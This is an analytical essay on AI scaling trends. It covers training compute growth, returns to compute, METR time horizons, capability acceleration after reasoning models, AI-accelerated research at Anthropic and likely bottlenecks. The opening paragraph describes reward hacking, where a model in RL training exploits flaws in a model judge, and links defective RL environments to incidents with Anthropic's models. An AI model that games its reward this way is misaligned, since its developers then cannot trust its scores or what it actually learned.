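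Grading may be harder to scale than creating tasks. A program can check a number or run code, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) points out that fixed rules don't extend to complex tasks. The usual alternative is to use a model as a judge, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. More RL compute makes the problem worse because the model gets more chances to find a flaw and is rewarded each time it exploits one. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the company's evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents involving its models.

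## Capability trends set against compute and spending

Released models combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Researchers can compare how fast these models improve with how fast labs increase their compute and spending. "Returns to compute" may mean how far loss falls per extra FLOP, how much a capability score rises per extra FLOP, or how much economic value each extra dollar produces. These three measures can move in different directions.

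### Diminishing returns and steady progress

In the example below, a lab's training compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows 15-fold. The reducible loss starts at the value the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for Gopher's compute budget and follows that formula's power law. The capability score is invented and rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The first training run costs $100 million, also an invented figure, and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year.

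| Year | Training compute | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Fall in loss that year | Capability score | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.157 | | 100 | $100 million |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 112 | $350 million |
| 2 | 25 | 225 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 124 | $1.2 billion |
| 3 | 125 | 3,375 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 135 | $4.3 billion |

The loss falls by less each year, while the score keeps rising by about 12 points. Capability per FLOP also falls, since the third year's 12 points take 25 times as much extra compute as the first year's. The score rises steadily only because the lab multiplies its compute and efficiency every year. If either grew more slowly, the score would immediately rise more slowly.

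The third year's points also cost about 12 times as much as the first year's. That could still be a good investment, because the economic value of a benchmark point varies. Software that fills in 95% of a tax return correctly may be nearly worthless if an accountant has to check every line, and a slightly better version could save the accountant's fee. The value of the lab's models must grow at least 3.5-fold a year to keep economic value per dollar from falling.

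### How fast training compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November. Labs have used more chips, trained for longer and bought better hardware. Training costs have grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, largely because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

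The highest estimate of training compute for any one model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In October, Aatish Bhatia of The New York Times put its training at nearly 10^27 operations, over 50 million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018. Our World in Data gives 9.4 × 10^26. Both figures come from Epoch AI, so they don't confirm each other. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces Bhatia's count to Epoch AI's estimates, and Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's database.

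The estimate looks plausible after a rough hardware check. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for recent hardware, the training would take about 109 days.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. The GPT-1 figure below comes from Parekh (2026), *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, and the GPT-3 figure comes from the 6ND rule.

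| Starting model | Training compute | Average growth per year up to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | About 9 times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 times |

The first rate is misleadingly high because GPT-1 was a small research model. The last row is a better guide to the present. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The record has therefore grown much more slowly than the long-run trend for over a year, although this slowdown barely changes an average that begins in 2020.

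That slowdown applies only to runs with a public compute estimate. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run could be missing. But Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP to train suggests that at least some of the missing models are smaller.

### What the counts leave out

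Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts the compute used for pretraining and fine-tuning the given model. That excludes failed runs, small test models and the training of any teacher model. Whether the figures include reinforcement learning is less clear. An estimate based on chips and training time may include it, while one based on parameters and training tokens can easily miss it.

The count also gives every arithmetic operation equal weight. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A lab that switches to the shorter format can therefore double its FLOP without buying more chips, and some of the growth in the statistics may come from changes like this.

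The leading labs don't publish how they divide their chips between final training runs, experiments and serving users, and there is little evidence on how much goes to experiments. In *expenditure horizon* tests from July 2026, METR had AI agents try to speed up the NanoGPT contest's training code, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to four machines full of H100 chips. It also says experiment compute is a substantial share of the cost of frontier research, but doesn't give a percentage.

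For serving, there is at least one large number. Parekh cites Google's figure of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. If the models that processed them had 50 billion active parameters on average, which is a guess, the work took about

2 × 50 billion × 3.2 quadrillion = 3.2 × 10^26 operations a month

At that rate, Google would use as much compute serving its users in three months as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The actual amount of compute Google uses to serve them could easily be several times lower, since many of its tokens probably go through small models and software can reuse some calculations. Even so, a chart of final training runs is a poor guide to a company's total compute use.

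### Which capability measures sped up

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, examined four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date.

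A flexible curve can follow old data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested every curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best.

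Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning brought a one-off jump and then progress about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's November figures fit this pattern, with the best score on its index rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

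The date of the speed-up is more certain than the shape of the curve. On individual measures, several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study can't distinguish a single step up in pace from continuing acceleration. The researchers also already knew that reasoning models had succeeded when they chose where to divide the data, which gave the pair of lines some advantage.

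WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs haven't focused their RL on such conditions. That would explain the result if recent gains come mainly from RL on similar tasks. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of pace. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

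### Time horizons

To measure capability, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and that the results would depend heavily on a few broken ones.

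The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

This growth can look incompatible with diminishing returns, but a simple model shows that it isn't. If a task has n steps and the model makes a fatal mistake on each with a small probability p, it finishes with a probability of about e^(−pn). It therefore succeeds half the time when

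n = 0.69/p

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a smaller cut can add more steps when errors are already rare. Cutting errors from 2% to 1% extends the horizon from about 35 steps to 69, while cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1% extends it from about 350 to 690.

Suppose the error rate fell in proportion to the reducible loss in the first table, by 38% a year. The horizon would then double only every 17 months. METR's much faster rate suggests that pretraining loss, falling at its ordinary pace, can't explain all of the growth in the horizon. RL is an obvious candidate for the rest, since it can train a model to detect its mistakes and recover from them. The calculation is crude, because the steps in real tasks aren't equally hard and nobody has shown that error rates fall in proportion to reducible loss.

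Changes to the tasks also affect the trend. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced some tasks and added longer ones, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth from about tenfold to 17-fold a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The task set had changed again by November, so that month's longer doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026.

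The horizon is also a weak guide to performance on work that is hard to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that scores are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it.

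### Why a trend doesn't identify its cause

Training compute and everything else that labs improve have both grown quickly for years, so a rising score alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.7 powers of ten. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 20 points, growth in compute accounts for all 14. If it is worth 6 points, compute accounts for about 4, and other changes account for the remaining 10.

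A change of pace is more informative because it rules out some causes. Compute had already been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so that growth can't explain why scores began rising faster in late 2024. The record for training compute has grown slowly since Grok 4, so bigger runs are an even less likely explanation for the progress since then. But a change of pace can't separate the effects of heavier RL and longer reasoning, because the two arrived together. METR's time horizon has the same problem, and it is even harder to interpret because agents also got better software and tools.

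METR's study of Anthropic used the company's internal data. According to Globaia's summary, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

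Compute can still contribute to progress even if faster growth in compute is ruled out. If growth in compute added 5 points a year both before and after the speed-up, it contributed to progress throughout but not to the change of pace. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Adding other labs' models to the data cuts the estimate from about 2 times to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was catching up in 2025, or too low if other labs had tuned their older models more heavily for the tests. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

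Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that depends partly on why progress speeds up. Anthropic crosses it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

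### The claim that scaling is reaching its limits

Every five years, a panel of experts assesses the state of AI for Stanford University's AI100 study. The latest report came out on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

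One of the predictions was about longer reasoning, which had already been driving progress since September 2024, two years before the report. The prediction about algorithms looks better, since Kaplan wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capability. Evidence for the prediction of smaller models is mixed. Anthropic's modest training runs fit it, but GPT-6 Astra took more compute than any earlier model with a public estimate.

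The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released within a month of the AI100 report show that pretraining has kept improving despite the shortage of data. Caputo's 2025 report that pretraining might be hitting a wall has dated too, although it was a fair reading of OpenAI's products at the time. The AI100 panel seems to have expected something similar, and warned that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

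*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted more specifically that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once RL training took up a sizeable part of labs' compute and its share could no longer keep rising as quickly. METR's November figure shows no clear sign of a slowdown so far, but the reasoning is still sound, and the forecast also covers 2027.

Epoch AI's view is nearly the opposite of the panel's. On its November page, Epoch describes AI progress as a story "dominated by scale" and expects the trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030. The page presents growth in compute alongside growth in capability. This is good evidence that labs have scaled up but, for the reasons above, weak evidence of how much scaling contributed to the capability gains.

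The panel concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in economic statistics or company returns. This conclusion is about value per dollar, so it could be true even if capability per FLOP remains good. It could also be true of an investment that will eventually pay off. Suppose every dollar spent on data centres brings in two dollars two years later, and spending doubles every year. This year's revenue then comes from spending a quarter as large as this year's, so it covers only half of what companies are spending now. The accounts would look even worse if the revenue never came, but a snapshot taken during a boom isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

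### What could slow growth next

Hardware for a much larger training run already exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each H100 equivalent did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about 18 days. In nine months it could complete a run 15 times as large, if engineers could keep so many chips working together.

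Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Training time has been growing by about 1.4 times a year. If it stopped growing, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless labs added chips faster.

Chip supply is a bigger obstacle. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's total, though most of it probably still goes elsewhere. Their share can't keep rising indefinitely. If the top labs had a fifth of the world's compute and grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would have all of it in a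 little over two years.

From then on, faster growth would require the whole industry, which already invests nearly $1 trillion a year, to spend more on chips and data centres. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, growing total compute fivefold each year would mean spending 3.4 times as much each year. Spending would exceed $11 trillion a year after two years, roughly a third of the US economy. Funding would run out well before then, so compute growth at the top labs will probably have to slow towards that of total chip production within a few years.

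Power and permission to build affect how quickly companies can use the chips they buy. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million US homes, takes around two years to build. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times Colossus 2's current capacity. Local opposition could add delays. Constantin reports that US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November's elections.

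Compute for experiments could also become scarce, even at a lab with plenty of AI researchers. If experiments make up 80% of the cost of research and AI does everything else for free, each dollar buys only 1.25 times as much research. AI could still raise this figure by choosing better experiments. So far the limit hasn't been severe, and Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further.

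Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that a doubling of pace with AI labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. He adds that research could also slow if compute doesn't grow and many better algorithms work only at larger scales.
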